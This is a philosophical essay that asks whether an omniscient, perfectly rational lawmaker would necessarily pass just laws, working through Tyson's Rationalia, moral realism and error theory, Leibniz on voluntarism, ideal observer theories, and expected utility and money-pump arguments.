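# Would an Omniscient, Perfectly Rational Lawmaker Necessarily Pass Just Laws?

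## The question and the argument behind it

In the summer of 2016, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson proposed on Twitter an imaginary country called Rationalia, with a one-line constitution: "All policy shall be based on the weight of ..." Many of the people who wrote about the idea disliked it, and their dispute with Tyson raises the more general ethical question of whether a lawmaker who knew everything and reasoned without fault would have to pass just laws. The answer depends partly on whether there are facts about justice to know, and partly on whether being rational requires having good goals or only choosing good means to whatever goals one has.

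The idea began as cocktail-party talk at a science festival in the Canary Islands, and the physicist Brian Cox supplied the constitution. Tyson explained how the country would work in an essay on the website of the Hayden Planetarium, which he directs in New York. For example, anyone who wants to introduce capital punishment must first propose a reason for it. If the reason is that executions deter murder, researchers find out whether they do, and the proposal fails if they don't.

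Evidence can settle only part of a dispute over the death penalty. Researchers can establish whether executions lower the murder rate, but someone had to propose deterrence as the thing to test. Crime statistics are irrelevant to another citizen's view that murderers deserve to die. Even if the penalty does deter, an opponent may object that the state will sometimes execute an innocent person. Research can estimate how often that would happen, but someone still has to decide how many prevented murders would make up for one wrongful execution, or whether any number would.

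Most of the critics made some version of this point. The sociologist Jeffrey Guhin argued in Slate (2016) that data cannot tell anyone how to weigh tradition against efficiency, or whether to end the life of a severely disabled baby. The Humanist's *Neil deGrasse Tyson's #Rationalia* uses a distinction from economics between positive statements (about what is the case) and normative ones (about what is good or ought to be done). It argues that two people can accept all the same positive statements and still reach different conclusions about policy. The philosopher Erik Angner, discussing whether governments should make facemasks mandatory, gives the everyday example that whether to take an umbrella depends on how much one minds getting wet as well as on the probability of rain.

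The critics also cited history. Guhin pointed out that nineteenth-century scientists thought the weight of evidence supported slavery, and that phrenology and eugenics were once considered good science. Mercatus Center's *The Rationalia Fallacy* adds the French revolutionary Terror and Stalin's scientific socialism to the list. Jacques Rousseau, who teaches critical thinking at the University of Cape Town, replied in Synapses' *Scientism and the limitations of logic* that eugenicists abused the scientific method, and that science at least corrects its mistakes. The reply is stronger for an omniscient lawmaker, who would not believe in phrenology because it is false.

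A case from North Carolina is harder to answer in this way. The journalist Kelsey Atherton described it in Popular Science's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Doubles Down On Rationalia*. The state's legislature commissioned a study of voting habits by race, and in 2013 it used the results to pass voting restrictions that targeted African Americans. A federal court later struck the restrictions down. Nothing in Atherton's account suggests that the study was mistaken. The legislators' purpose was bad, and better data would have helped them target African Americans more accurately.

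### Tyson's answer

Tyson knew that people wondered where Rationalia would get its morals. His first reply was that the US Bill of Rights has no discussion of morals either. It does not forbid killing, although one amendment bars soldiers from lodging in private homes without the owner's consent.

This defence is weaker than it looks. The Bill of Rights may contain no arguments about morality, but its ban on cruel and unusual punishments is hardly morally neutral. American legislators are also free to vote for a bill because they think it fair. But Rationalia's constitution allows policy to rest only on the weight of evidence, so values can shape policy only if they count as evidence.

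Tyson's other reply tries to show how they could. Rationalia could set up an "Office of Morality", where people would propose and debate moral codes, and researchers would study which codes the citizens would embrace. Research in psychology and neuroscience would establish how much freedom people are willing to give up for security. This research is feasible, but it yields facts about what people accept, and Tyson's own examples show why that isn't enough. He admits that countries don't always get morality right, and mentions that the US Constitution permitted slavery for 76 years and went 131 years without securing women's right to vote. A survey of American voters in 1790 might well have found that they accepted slavery. Calling the country mistaken, as Tyson does, requires a standard other than what its voters embraced.

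Rousseau's partial defence of Tyson runs into the same difficulty. He argues that emotions and preferences are themselves data, so a policy based on evidence can take them into account. For example, he says it would be irrational to pass a law that people hated so much that they could not comply with it. That's true if the legislators care about compliance, as Rousseau says we do ("We care, for example, about compliance with the law"), because that concern makes public anger a reason against the bill.

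Tyson may have meant something more modest. The mathematician Daniel Litt (2016), in *Rationalia, USA*, thinks Tyson took it as too obvious to mention that a country must decide what is good before it tries to achieve it. On this reading, the proposal is sensible and not very radical, since, as Litt points out, agencies in Washington already routinely generate data and analysis for policy-makers. The proposal would then guide the choice of means but not of ends, so it would not ensure that the laws are just.

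Real researchers are slow and fallible, though, and that might be the whole problem. In Popular Science's *Neil deGrasse Tyson’s Proposed “Rationalia” Government Won’t Work*, Atherton had earlier imagined a single ruler named Neil who sets policy by precisely measuring the weight of evidence. Atherton thought that even Neil's choice of what to count as evidence would probably come down to values. If Neil had all the evidence there is and never drew a bad inference, he would no longer have to make that choice. It is much less clear whether he would still have to supply values, and the answer depends on what "omniscient", "rational" and "just" mean.

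### Omniscience, rationality and just laws

On the usual definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* sets out, a lawmaker is omniscient if it knows every true proposition. An omniscient lawmaker knows, for example, whether executions deter murder. Whether it also knows that slavery is unjust depends on whether "slavery is unjust" is the kind of sentence that can be true.

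A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A minister who wants low unemployment only because work makes people happier has people's happiness as a final goal, and would stop wanting low unemployment if work turned out to make people miserable.

Instrumental rationality means ranking outcomes consistently and choosing the best means to one's final goals, whatever they are. If a government wants fewer murders and learns that street lighting prevents some but executions prevent none, it is instrumentally rational to spend the money for executions on lighting instead. Rationalia would also be instrumentally rational if it worked as Tyson hopes.

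Substantive rationality is instrumental rationality plus having final goals that there is good reason to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that he will start one if and only if he sets himself to press a certain button. If he presses it, he is instrumentally rational because his action fits his beliefs and desires perfectly, but he is not substantively rational if there is no good reason to want a nuclear war.

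Philosophers disagree about whether the madman's failure is a failure of rationality. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report in *Structural Rationality* that some philosophers reserve the word for coherence among a person's attitudes. These philosophers accept that the madman may have every reason to leave the button alone, but they don't call him irrational for pressing it. It is debatable how far this dispute is only about a word. It matters whether the lawmaker is substantively rational or only instrumentally rational, because a claim that is true of the first kind of lawmaker may be false of the second.

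Someone who wants a gin and tonic may mix tonic with petrol, believing the petrol is gin. That person is coherent but still goes badly wrong. An omniscient lawmaker never makes this kind of mistake, because the means it believes to be best are the best. So if it also reasons perfectly and nobody coerces it, a terrible law can only come from its aims.

Finally, a just law is one that gives those subject to it what they are owed. If all citizens are owed an equal vote, a law that lets only landowners vote is unjust. Theories differ on what people are owed. Contract theories, for instance, justify principles of distributive justice (principles about who should get what) by showing that rational people would settle on them in a fair and impartial agreement, as Chung (2023) explains. We don't have to choose among such theories to ask whether a perfect lawmaker would pass just laws, provided that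 one of them is correct.

Some theorists will object that this definition is incomplete. They consider a law unjust, or at least illegitimate, if an unaccountable ruler imposes it, however good its content. If an omniscient lawmaker decreed, word for word, the tax code that an elected parliament would have passed, these theorists would object to the decree but not to the statute. They may be right, but their objection doesn't depend on what the lawmaker knows or how well it reasons. If the way a law is made settled whether it is just, no unaccountable lawmaker could pass just laws, and omniscience and rationality would be irrelevant. The interesting question is whether the content of the laws would give people what they are owed, whoever made them.

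### The argument

The case for answering yes starts from a natural thought about where bad laws come from. The legislators who voted for forced sterilisation believed a lot of nonsense about heredity. Others have known better and given in to prejudice or panic. Tyson holds that morals have typically improved as people rationally analysed the consequences of the old ones in the light of new knowledge. Take away all of the ignorance and all of the bad reasoning, and it can seem that injustice has nowhere left to come from. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

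1. There are facts about which laws are just.
2. An omniscient lawmaker knows these facts.
3. A perfectly rational lawmaker who knows which laws are just is moved decisively to pass just laws and no unjust ones.
4. Nothing stops the lawmaker from doing what it is decisively moved to do.
5. Therefore, an omniscient and perfectly rational lawmaker necessarily passes just laws.

Some of the premises are much more controversial than others. If premise 1 means that the facts hold whatever anyone thinks or wants, it is moral realism applied to laws, which many philosophers reject. Given premise 1, premise 2 follows from the definition of omniscience. Premise 4 is a stipulation that rules out vetoes, mutinies, and situations in which every available law would wrong somebody. Vetoes and mutinies are excluded because they could stop a lawmaker from passing a law it knew to be just, for reasons unrelated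 to its knowledge or rationality.

The remaining premise, premise 3, is the only one that mentions rationality. The word "decisively" matters in it. People often judge that they ought to do one thing and then do another. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, give the example of someone who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should go back to work on a conference paper. They conclude that deliberation produces the appropriate intentions only insofar as the agent is rational. The argument therefore needs a lawmaker who is perfectly rational as well as omniscient, because a weak-willed one could know exactly what to do and still not do it.

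However, curing weakness of will only ensures that lawmakers do what they judge they ought to do. Premise 3 needs more than this, because it starts from the knowledge that a law is *just*, not from the judgment that one ought to pass it. An atheist can know which dishes are kosher and see no reason to order them. If rationality is purely instrumental, it seems a lawmaker could know which laws are just in the same detached way. Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, notes that if practical rationality is only instrumental, this suggests that it is not always rational to be moral. A lawmaker would then make no mistake in ignoring justice if it did not serve the lawmaker's final goals.

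If "perfectly rational" means substantively rational, premise 3 is easier to defend, but a defender has to show that any lawmaker has good reason to include justice among its final goals, and that this reason is strong enough to prevail when justice conflicts with the other goals. Building justice into the definition doesn't show this. If a perfectly rational lawmaker is by definition one that always makes the right decision, including about justice, then it certainly passes just laws, but we learn nothing about rationality. Trent Horn illustrated the problem at the website Strange Notions when he joked that Rationalia is as useless as "Correctistan", a country whose constitution requires everyone always to make the correct decisions.

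Premises 1 and 3 are also in some tension. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe two broad views of judgments about what one ought to do. Realists hold that independent facts make such judgments true or false. Expressivists hold that the judgments express desires, plans and other attitudes that move people to act. Realists can supply the facts that premise 1 requires, but, as Wallace and Kiesewetter note, they have a harder time explaining how reasoning about those facts could produce an intention. Expressivists can easily explain the link to action, but in traditional expressivism there are no independent facts for an omniscient being to know. Anyone who wants to keep both premises has to explain how a single judgment can report a fact and also move the person who makes it to act.

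### One counterexample is enough

Because of the word "necessarily", the conclusion covers every possible omniscient and perfectly rational lawmaker, including ones that will never exist. A single coherent description of one that passes unjust laws is therefore enough to refute it. The description can be unlikely, as long as it doesn't contradict itself the way "a married bachelor" does.

The political philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would agree to if they had to choose before knowing who they were going to be. An essay on the blog Slate Star Codex says that a future king in that position would agree that oppression is bad, but a real king knows he is the king and would like to keep oppressing people. A critic of the argument thinks such a king could know every truth, reason flawlessly, and still oppress his subjects. He would know what they suffer and that it is unjust (if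 there is such a fact), and carry on because he prefers it. A defender has to show that this description contains a contradiction, either because the king can't really know all of this and remain unmoved, or because wanting to oppress people is itself a flaw in his rationality.

Even if the example of the king is coherent, it does not show that omniscient and rational lawmakers would usually be unjust, or that knowledge and good reasoning do nothing to improve laws. Those are claims about what is likely, and they need a different kind of evidence.

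The failure of premise 3 does not settle the question either, because a lawmaker could arrive at just laws in a way that does not depend on the argument. Oppression also harms the oppressor. Frightened people may work badly, hide their wealth and plot revolts, and an omniscient king knows exactly how much he loses as a result. If just laws always served his interests better than unjust ones, he would pass them out of pure selfishness. Instrumental rationality would be enough, even if he did not care about justice and there were no facts about it that hold whatever people think or want. But the word "necessarily" is a problem here too, because just laws would have to serve the ruler's interests better for every possible ruler in every possible situation, including a ruler whose subjects have no means of resisting.

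## What omniscience includes, and whether justice is something to know

An omniscient lawmaker knows what every possible law would do to every person who might live under it. The philosopher and jurist Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, in *Making the Case for God in terms of his Justice*, wrote that omniscience covers everything possible as well as everything actual, including truths about what would have happened if things had gone differently. A lawmaker needs these conditional truths more than most other truths, because it has to compare the bill it passes with all the alternatives.

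Suppose a government is considering a dam that would flood a valley. Ordinary planners would argue about rainfall, costs and how well the villagers would settle elsewhere. An omniscient lawmaker knows that the dam would prevent 212 drownings over the next century and drive 900 people from their homes, and it knows which eleven of the 900 would never get over the move. The main questions left for a public inquiry would be whether preventing the drownings justifies flooding the valley, and what the state owes the villagers if it does.

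Many disputes that look moral would end in the same way. People who argue about banning a drug often agree that fewer people should die from it, but disagree about whether a ban would help. In the debate over capital punishment, Paul S. MacDonald distinguishes wanting to abolish the penalty from calling it immoral. Those who only want to abolish it need to show that its supporters' current reasons fail by the supporters' own criteria, while those who call it immoral have to show that nothing could justify it, even in principle. Full factual knowledge might defeat the current reasons for executions, but it is much less obvious that it would show executions to be immoral.

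Knowledge on this scale might also change which laws are worth having. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in *The Constitution of Liberty* that if there were omniscient men, "there would be little case for liberty" (the Foundation for Economic Education published the passage as *The Case for Freedom* in 1960). He argued that nobody can tell in advance who will have the next good idea, so we have to let many people try. A freedom that only one person in a million will use may matter more to society than one that everybody uses, but we have to give it to everyone because we can't identify that person. An omniscient lawmaker could identify that person and give the freedom to no one else.

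A writer at Econlib (2017) admires Hayek's chapter but thinks he badly overstates this point, because there would still be a strong case for freedom even if we all knew our future wants and exactly how we would use our freedom. The objection seems right. Hayek treats freedom mainly as a way of finding things out, which an omniscient lawmaker doesn't need. But plenty of people think that adults are entitled to run their own lives, even if they do it badly. If the lawmaker knows that a woman will regret her marriage, it doesn't follow that the lawmaker may forbid the wedding.

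A complete list of the consequences would not settle whether the lawmaker owes her that choice, or how much the villagers' homes count against other people's lives. Hayek includes who is right when people disagree about what is good among the things we don't know. An omniscient lawmaker would know this too, if such disagreements have a right answer.

### Are there facts about justice?

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts, whatever anyone thinks or wants. If they are right and slavery is unjust, an omniscient lawmaker knows this, just as it knows the boiling point of water.

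Realists disagree about what sort of truth this is. Naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, or at least consist in them. A naturalist might say that the injustice of slavery is the suffering and domination that slaves endure. Someone who knew every fact of psychology, economics and history would then already know the facts about justice, though perhaps without recognising them under that name. Non-naturalists such as G. E. Moore deny that goodness reduces to anything else. If they are right, a lawmaker that was only a superb scientist could have perfect data on all 900 villagers and still miss the truth about what it owes them. An omniscient lawmaker would know this truth, but only because omniscience by definition includes every truth.

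Realism doesn't imply that every question has an answer either. Perhaps justice requires that adults can vote but allows adulthood to start at either 17 or 18. The lawmaker would then know that either voting age is just.

J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that there are no such facts. He agreed with the realists about what moral claims mean. Someone who calls slavery unjust intends to report an objective fact, one that gives everybody a reason to oppose slavery regardless of what they want. Mackie thought that all claims of this kind are false. He argued that differences between ways of life explain moral disagreement better than the idea that some societies perceive objective values and others perceive them badly. He also argued that objective values would be unlike anything else we know of, because just knowing about one would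 have to show a person what to do and make them want to do it.

If Mackie is right, the lawmaker knows a great deal about justice. It knows what people mean by the word, which laws they would find unfair, and how they came to feel that way. It also knows that "slavery is unjust" and "slavery is just" are both false. Mackie accepted that a court's decision can be just or unjust relative to a given legal standard, and that whether it meets the standard is an objective matter. But he denied that the standard itself has any objective authority over someone who rejects it. On his view, premise 1 and the conclusion of the argument are both false, because no law is just in the sense the argument requires.

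Constructivists hold that there are truths about justice, but that these depend on what people would accept from a certain standpoint or at the end of a certain procedure. In the best-known procedure, imagined by Rawls, people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. An omniscient lawmaker could not take part, because it knows who it is, but it would still know what people would choose, because it knows all conditional truths. So it would know what Rawls's theory counts as just, and premise 1 can be true without full-blown realism.

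But much depends on whose standpoint counts. Some followers of Kant believe that every rational agent's standpoint leads to the same principles, a large claim that needs its own argument. Sharon Street and other "Humean" constructivists think that a person's reasons follow from whatever values that person starts with. On their view, an omniscient king knows what follows from his own values and from his subjects' values. These may be very different, and nothing he knows implies that his subjects' values are the correct ones.

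### Justice as the lawmaker's will

Some theories seem to make the answer yes by definition, including the theory that justice is whatever the supreme lawmaker wills. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because the gods love it. Leibniz's *Meditation on the Common Concept of Justice* (c. 1703) opens with a similar question. It starts from the agreed premise that what God wills is just, then asks whether God wills it because it is just or whether it is just because God wills it.

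A lawmaker whose will defines justice can't pass an unjust law. This doesn't depend on its knowledge or rationality, because laws it chose by throwing dice would be equally just.

Leibniz thought that this view, which philosophers call voluntarism, would destroy God's justice. If "just" adds nothing to "done by God", there is no reason to praise God for being just. He says that offering one's will in place of a reason is the motto of a tyrant. He also thought voluntarism left hardly any difference between God and the devil. A powerful and malicious spirit that ran the world would still be wicked, even if people had to honour it out of fear.

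According to *Leibniz on Justice as a Common Concept* (2006), a paper in *The Leibniz Review*, Leibniz's remarks about the devil are not very convincing, but he also has a conceptual argument against voluntarism, the view that God's will determines what is just. He starts from the common agreement that God is just. If voluntarism were true, saying that God acts justly would mean no more than saying that he acts, and his will would take the place of reason. Acting that way fits the concept of a tyrant and contradicts the concept of a just being.

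A voluntarist can reply that "God is just" only means that nobody is entitled to call God to account. Leibniz finds something close to this in Thomas Hobbes, who held that God has a right to do anything because he is almighty. Leibniz is more persuasive when he turns to human rulers. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus defines justice as what suits the most powerful. If he were right, a supreme court could never give an unjust verdict, and the same act could be just under one judge and unjust under the next. Leibniz also mentions two tyrants of Sicily, a father and son both called Dionysius. The father was crueller but stayed in power, while the son lost his throne and became a schoolmaster in Corinth. Nobody thinks that the father's acts were more just because he kept his throne.

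Later in the *Meditation*, Leibniz imagines an immortal and invulnerable person who has nothing to fear or hope from us. He says Hobbes would give this person an absolute right over us. An omniscient lawmaker with enough power would be in much the same position, and on Hobbes's view its subjects could not complain of injustice whatever it did to them. Anyone who thinks they could is using a standard that the lawmaker's will didn't create.

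The lawmaker's will does settle some things. Driving on the left is obligatory in Britain only because the authorities chose that side. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, Francisco Suárez (1548–1617) drew a similar distinction as a compromise. He held that the obligation to obey a law comes from God as lawgiver, but that what is morally good does not. On this view, a lawmaker can make an act illegal by deciding to, but can't make it wrong in itself.

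Leibniz thought that the principles of justice are eternal truths like those of arithmetic. The differences between the successive square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and he thought it would be ridiculous to suppose that God or the angels find anything else. He expected the same certainty about justice, once we have its definition. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Leibniz and Hobbes start from very different definitions, and that it is hard to show by pure reason why we should prefer either. An omniscient lawmaker would know which is correct, if one of them is, but the comparison with arithmetic doesn't prove that one is.

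Leibniz also didn't think knowledge was enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Ethics* explains that he defined justice as the charity of the wise, or love guided by wisdom. For him, wisdom is knowledge of the good and belongs to the understanding, while goodness is the inclination to do good to everyone and belongs to the will. Leibniz says a ruler who lacks wisdom and good will can make very bad laws. His God has both, so God's laws are always just. Whether perfect wisdom would bring good will with it is a separate question.

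### The ideal observer

Ideal observer theories put an imaginary judge where the voluntarists put an actual ruler. Roderick Firth gave the classic modern version in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his analysis, to call a law right is roughly to say that any ideal observer would approve of it. He gave the observer six characteristics:

- It is omniscient about non-moral facts.
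- It is omnipercipient, which means that it can imagine all of those facts at once, as vividly as if it were perceiving them.
- It is disinterested, so it doesn't favour any particular person or group as such.
- It is dispassionate, so it feels no jealousy, personal hatred or other emotion aimed at particular individuals.
- It is consistent.
- In other respects it is normal.

Firth restricted the ideal observer's omniscience to non-moral facts to avoid a circular definition. If the observer already knew what was right, defining "right" as what the observer approves of would be useless.

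Omnipercipience goes beyond knowing truths. Derek Baker's *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* mentions an objection by David Sobel and Connie Rosati to the idea of full information. They argue that a fully informed person could not know what it is like to be surprised, and so would not be fully informed. One can reply that what surprise feels like isn't a truth in the ordinary sense. But if so, a lawmaker could know every truth about hunger without knowing what it is like to starve, which Firth's observer must be able to imagine.

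Firth also listed disinterest and dispassion separately, and he needed to. A father who can save either his own daughter or two other people's children might know every fact about the case, including how much the other parents would grieve, and imagine their grief perfectly. He may still save his daughter, and it's hard to say what fact he has overlooked. Someone might answer that anyone who fully imagined another person's pain would want it to stop as much as if it were his own. This is probably true of some people, but not of a sadist, who would enjoy the pain more if he could imagine it better. The answer could cover the sadist only by counting his failure to care as a failure of imagination, which would assume the impartiality it was supposed to explain.

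On Firth's theory, an omniscient lawmaker knows which laws are right, because it knows all conditional truths, including what an ideal observer would approve of. But it isn't itself an ideal observer unless it also meets Firth's other conditions. An omniscient king who favours his own clan could know which laws an ideal observer would reject and still pass them.

Richard Brandt argued that ideal observers could disagree with one another, which would be a further problem. After fieldwork among the Hopi in Arizona, he reported that children there sometimes caught birds and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and that the adults didn't object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why their attitude differed from his own, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but didn't find one. If people with the same beliefs about birds can still have different attitudes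 to hurting them, giving both sides more information may not make them agree.

Firth's conditions allow this because normal people vary. Two ideal observers could read the file on the dam, with no relatives in the valley and no grudge against anyone there. One might still care most about the number of lives saved, and the other about what the state does to the people it evicts.

Thomas Carson, in *The Status of Morality* (1984), also argued that ideal observers could disagree. Charles Taliaferro defended the opposite view, and Carson replied to him in *Could Ideal Observers Disagree?* (1989). The critics have the easier task, because the theory requires *all* possible ideal observers to agree and a single coherent pair who disagree would refute it.

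If the two observers disagree about the dam, then ideal observers would neither all approve of it nor all disapprove, so on Firth's analysis it is neither right nor wrong. One could say instead that the dam is right for people whose own idealised selves would approve of it, and wrong for everyone else. The lawmaker would then have several standards of justice to know, and no reason to prefer one of them. Or one could add conditions, such as a particular kind of benevolence, until every observer agrees. But each moral condition we add to the observer reduces what we can learn from its approval.

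### Whether information would improve the lawmaker's desires

Perhaps knowledge would change what the lawmaker wants. Brandt developed this idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He thought people acquire many desires and aversions in poor ways, from false beliefs, a few untypical examples, or the attitudes of those around them. His test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, has a person repeatedly bring the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. A desire is rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades.

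Some unjust laws rest on desires that would fade if the people who held them took in the facts. Suppose a councillor wants to keep Roma families out of his town because his grandfather told him stories about thieves. He might stop wanting to if he really took in what the families were like. A lawmaker that knew everything and could picture it would have been through this kind of therapy as thoroughly as possible.

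However, the test does not guarantee which desires a person will end up with. A man may want power for its own sake, and still want it however often he pictures what it does to other people, so his desire passes the test. Vivid information can also make people worse. A judge who forces herself to picture every minute of a murder may want punishments that she would have called barbaric the day before. Another judge, who pictures the same murder and the killer's whole childhood, may become more lenient. So might the first judge, if she pictured the childhood last. To say which of these changes is an improvement, we need some standard other than the fact that information caused it.

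Baker reports a similar worry from Donald Hubin. On an account like Brandt's, information may merely cause desires to change, as strong coffee can, and it isn't clear why the resulting desires should count as more rational.

The philosopher Michael Smith asks for more than Brandt does. On his view, a rational desire must also survive well-informed critical self-reflection. Baker suggests that this might involve people asking whether they have imagined one situation more vividly than its rival, or whether they have given their own point of view more weight than their neighbour's. A lawmaker who took the second question seriously would probably pass better laws. But that question is a demand for impartiality, and, as Baker says, it is debatable which of these questions belong to rationality. If this one does, some goals are irrational, and that claim needs its own argument.

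### Could an omniscient lawmaker deliberate?

Baker himself argues, more radically, that with certain provisos a perfectly rational omniscient agent is impossible. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something. But an omniscient lawmaker knows on Monday that it will sign the dam bill on Friday, so it seems pointless for it to spend the week deciding whether to sign. The same goes for everything else it will ever do, so it can't rationally deliberate about anything.

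Baker refines this to meet an obvious objection, that people often know what they will do because they have decided to do it. Such knowledge depends on deliberation and does not block it. The problem comes from knowledge with another source, such as a complete description of one's brain and the laws of nature. An omniscient lawmaker also has this second kind of knowledge, with no room for doubt.

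David Hunt objected to earlier arguments of this type that they treat the agent as a fatalist. From the fact that I will sign, it doesn't follow that I can't avoid signing. Baker accepts that this doesn't follow in general, but tries to show that it holds for an omniscient and perfectly rational agent. Let *p* be "the lawmaker signs the bill", and let □ mean that something is inevitable given what is in the lawmaker's power from now on. Bel means that the lawmaker believes something, and Dec that it decides on it. In outline, the argument runs:

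*p* → Bel(*p*) → □Bel(*p*) → □¬Dec(¬*p*) → □*p*

If the lawmaker will sign, it believes that it will, because it is omniscient. It can't drop this belief at will, because the belief is certain and doesn't rest on a decision. While it is certain that it will sign, and knows that signing depends on its deciding to, it can't rationally decide not to. If it can't decide not to sign, not signing is out of its power.

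The argument is a serious problem for its main target, Smith's theory that a person's reasons for action depend on what an omniscient and perfectly rational version of that person would do or advise. Baker deliberately takes no position on narrower theories, including Firth's theory of moral rightness. The question about just laws doesn't use the lawmaker to explain what reasons or justice are, so someone answering it can make some replies to the argument that Baker thinks Smith can't.

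One is to let the lawmaker act without deliberating. Peter Railton argues that conscious deliberation is a failsafe that corrects our unreflective dispositions when they go wrong. A lawmaker whose dispositions never went wrong would not need it. Baker replies that deliberation still looks like a rational capacity, and that Smith needs it to explain what makes an agent's desires rational. But premise 3 requires only that the lawmaker be moved decisively to pass just laws, not that it deliberate first.

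Another option is for the lawmaker to set aside its forecast of its own behaviour while it thinks, as a teacher marking essays sets aside what she knows about her students' taste in music. Baker objects that this makes sense only if an independent standard determines which information is irrelevant or misleading. Smith can't appeal to such a standard, because on his theory the ideal agent's choices determine the right answer. The lawmaker can appeal to one if there are independent facts about justice.

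We could also suppose that the lawmaker doesn't know what it will do. Baker warns that it then can't know anything that would let it work this out. For example, it can't know how many people will drown in the valley over the next century if that number would reveal whether it built the dam. But it can still know how many would drown with the dam and how many without it, which are the numbers it needs to decide whether to build it.

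If none of this worked, no omniscient and perfectly rational lawmaker would be possible. It would then be true that all such lawmakers pass just laws, but only in the empty sense in which all round squares are red, and it would be equally true that they all pass unjust ones. It is more useful to take "omniscient" to allow for ignorance of one's own future decisions and of anything that would reveal them. A lawmaker like this can still know which bill is just, if there is such a fact. If it is also sure that it always does what is just, it can work out what it will do, but that knowledge is based on deliberation, and Baker accepts knowledge of that kind.

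## How goals and preferences enter rational choice

An omniscient lawmaker knows what would happen under every bill it could pass, but it still has to choose one. Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The same encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* describes decision theory of this kind as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which values and preferences are appropriate. If rationality involves nothing more, a lawmaker's goals have to come from something other than its rationality.

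### Expected utility

The umbrella Angner mentioned when discussing facemasks is also a textbook example in decision theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through it with numbers. Suppose Ruth is going for a long walk and the chance of rain is 60%. If she takes her umbrella, she will stay dry but have to carry it. If she leaves it at home, she will get wet if it rains and walk dry with her hands free if it doesn't. She likes walking dry without the umbrella best and getting wet least, so we give these outcomes utilities of 10 and 0, and give carrying the umbrella a utility of 5.

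The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the act makes each of them:

EU(*A*) = Σ P<sub>A</sub>(*o*) × U(*o*)

Here P<sub>A</sub>(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* if Ruth does *A*, and U(*o*) is the utility of *o*. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, because she is certain to end up dry and encumbered. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so Ruth should take the umbrella.

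Omar has heard the same forecast and ranks the outcomes in the same order, but his utilities are 8, 4 and 2. For him, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so he should leave it at home.

Most decision theorists today treat utility as a measure of preference, not happiness, and the gaps between these numbers reflect which gambles a person would accept. Ruth's 5 is halfway between her 0 and her 10, so she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and a 50% chance of a free, dry walk (with a soaking otherwise). Omar's 4 is only a third of the way from 2 to 8, so he is indifferent at a one-in-three chance. The actual chance of staying dry is 40%, so Ruth should take the umbrella and Omar should leave it behind. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Doubling all of Ruth's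 utilities and adding 7 to each wouldn't change what she should do.

Preferences can be about anything, and they need not be selfish or sensible. Someone can prefer giving money to charity over spending it on dinners, or prefer dying over letting his child die. Adler, Finkelstein and Huang (2003), in *Preferences and Rational Choice*, point out that on the traditional economic model it is not irrational to spend the day picking blades of grass instead of earning money. A tyrant's preferences fit this model as well as a saint's, as long as they are consistent.

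### The axioms and the money pump

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known argument for the formula. As the Alignment Forum's *expected utility* summarises it, they set out four axioms of rationality and proved that an agent who satisfies them has preferences that maximise expected utility. In plain words, the axioms are:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. A minister who can neither rank saving a cathedral against saving a wetland nor call them equally good violates this axiom.
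- **Transitivity.** If she prefers a bridge to a tunnel and a tunnel to a ferry, she prefers a bridge to a ferry.
- **Independence.** Adding the same chance of something else to both options doesn't reverse her preference. If she prefers a bridge to a tunnel, she also prefers a coin toss between a bridge and a stadium to a coin toss between a tunnel and a stadium.
- **Continuity.** Nothing is so good or so bad that probabilities can't make up for it. If she ranks the bridge above the tunnel and the tunnel above the ferry, she prefers a gamble between bridge and ferry to a certain tunnel when the bridge is likely enough, and prefers the tunnel when the bridge is unlikely enough.

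If a lawmaker's preferences satisfy all four conditions, there is a utility function for which it always prefers the option with the highest expected utility. The proof constructs this function from the lawmaker's preferences, so the function only describes what the lawmaker already prefers and can't determine what it should prefer.

The usual way to defend the axioms is to show that people who break them will pay money and get nothing in return. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a man in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. His preferences therefore form a cycle. A corrupt dean charges him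 $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, $20 to swap that for the associate one, and $20 to swap back to the full professorship. He ends up with the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

One reply is that the professor should have foreseen the loss. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* states the objection that an agent who knows she is being exploited can avoid it. Suppose the professor knows all three offers in advance. He can predict that if he holds the associate contract, he will pay to get the full professorship back. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave him where he started, with $60 less. He would rather stay an assistant professor with $20 less, so he refuses the second swap, and the dean makes only $20, for a change the professor wanted.

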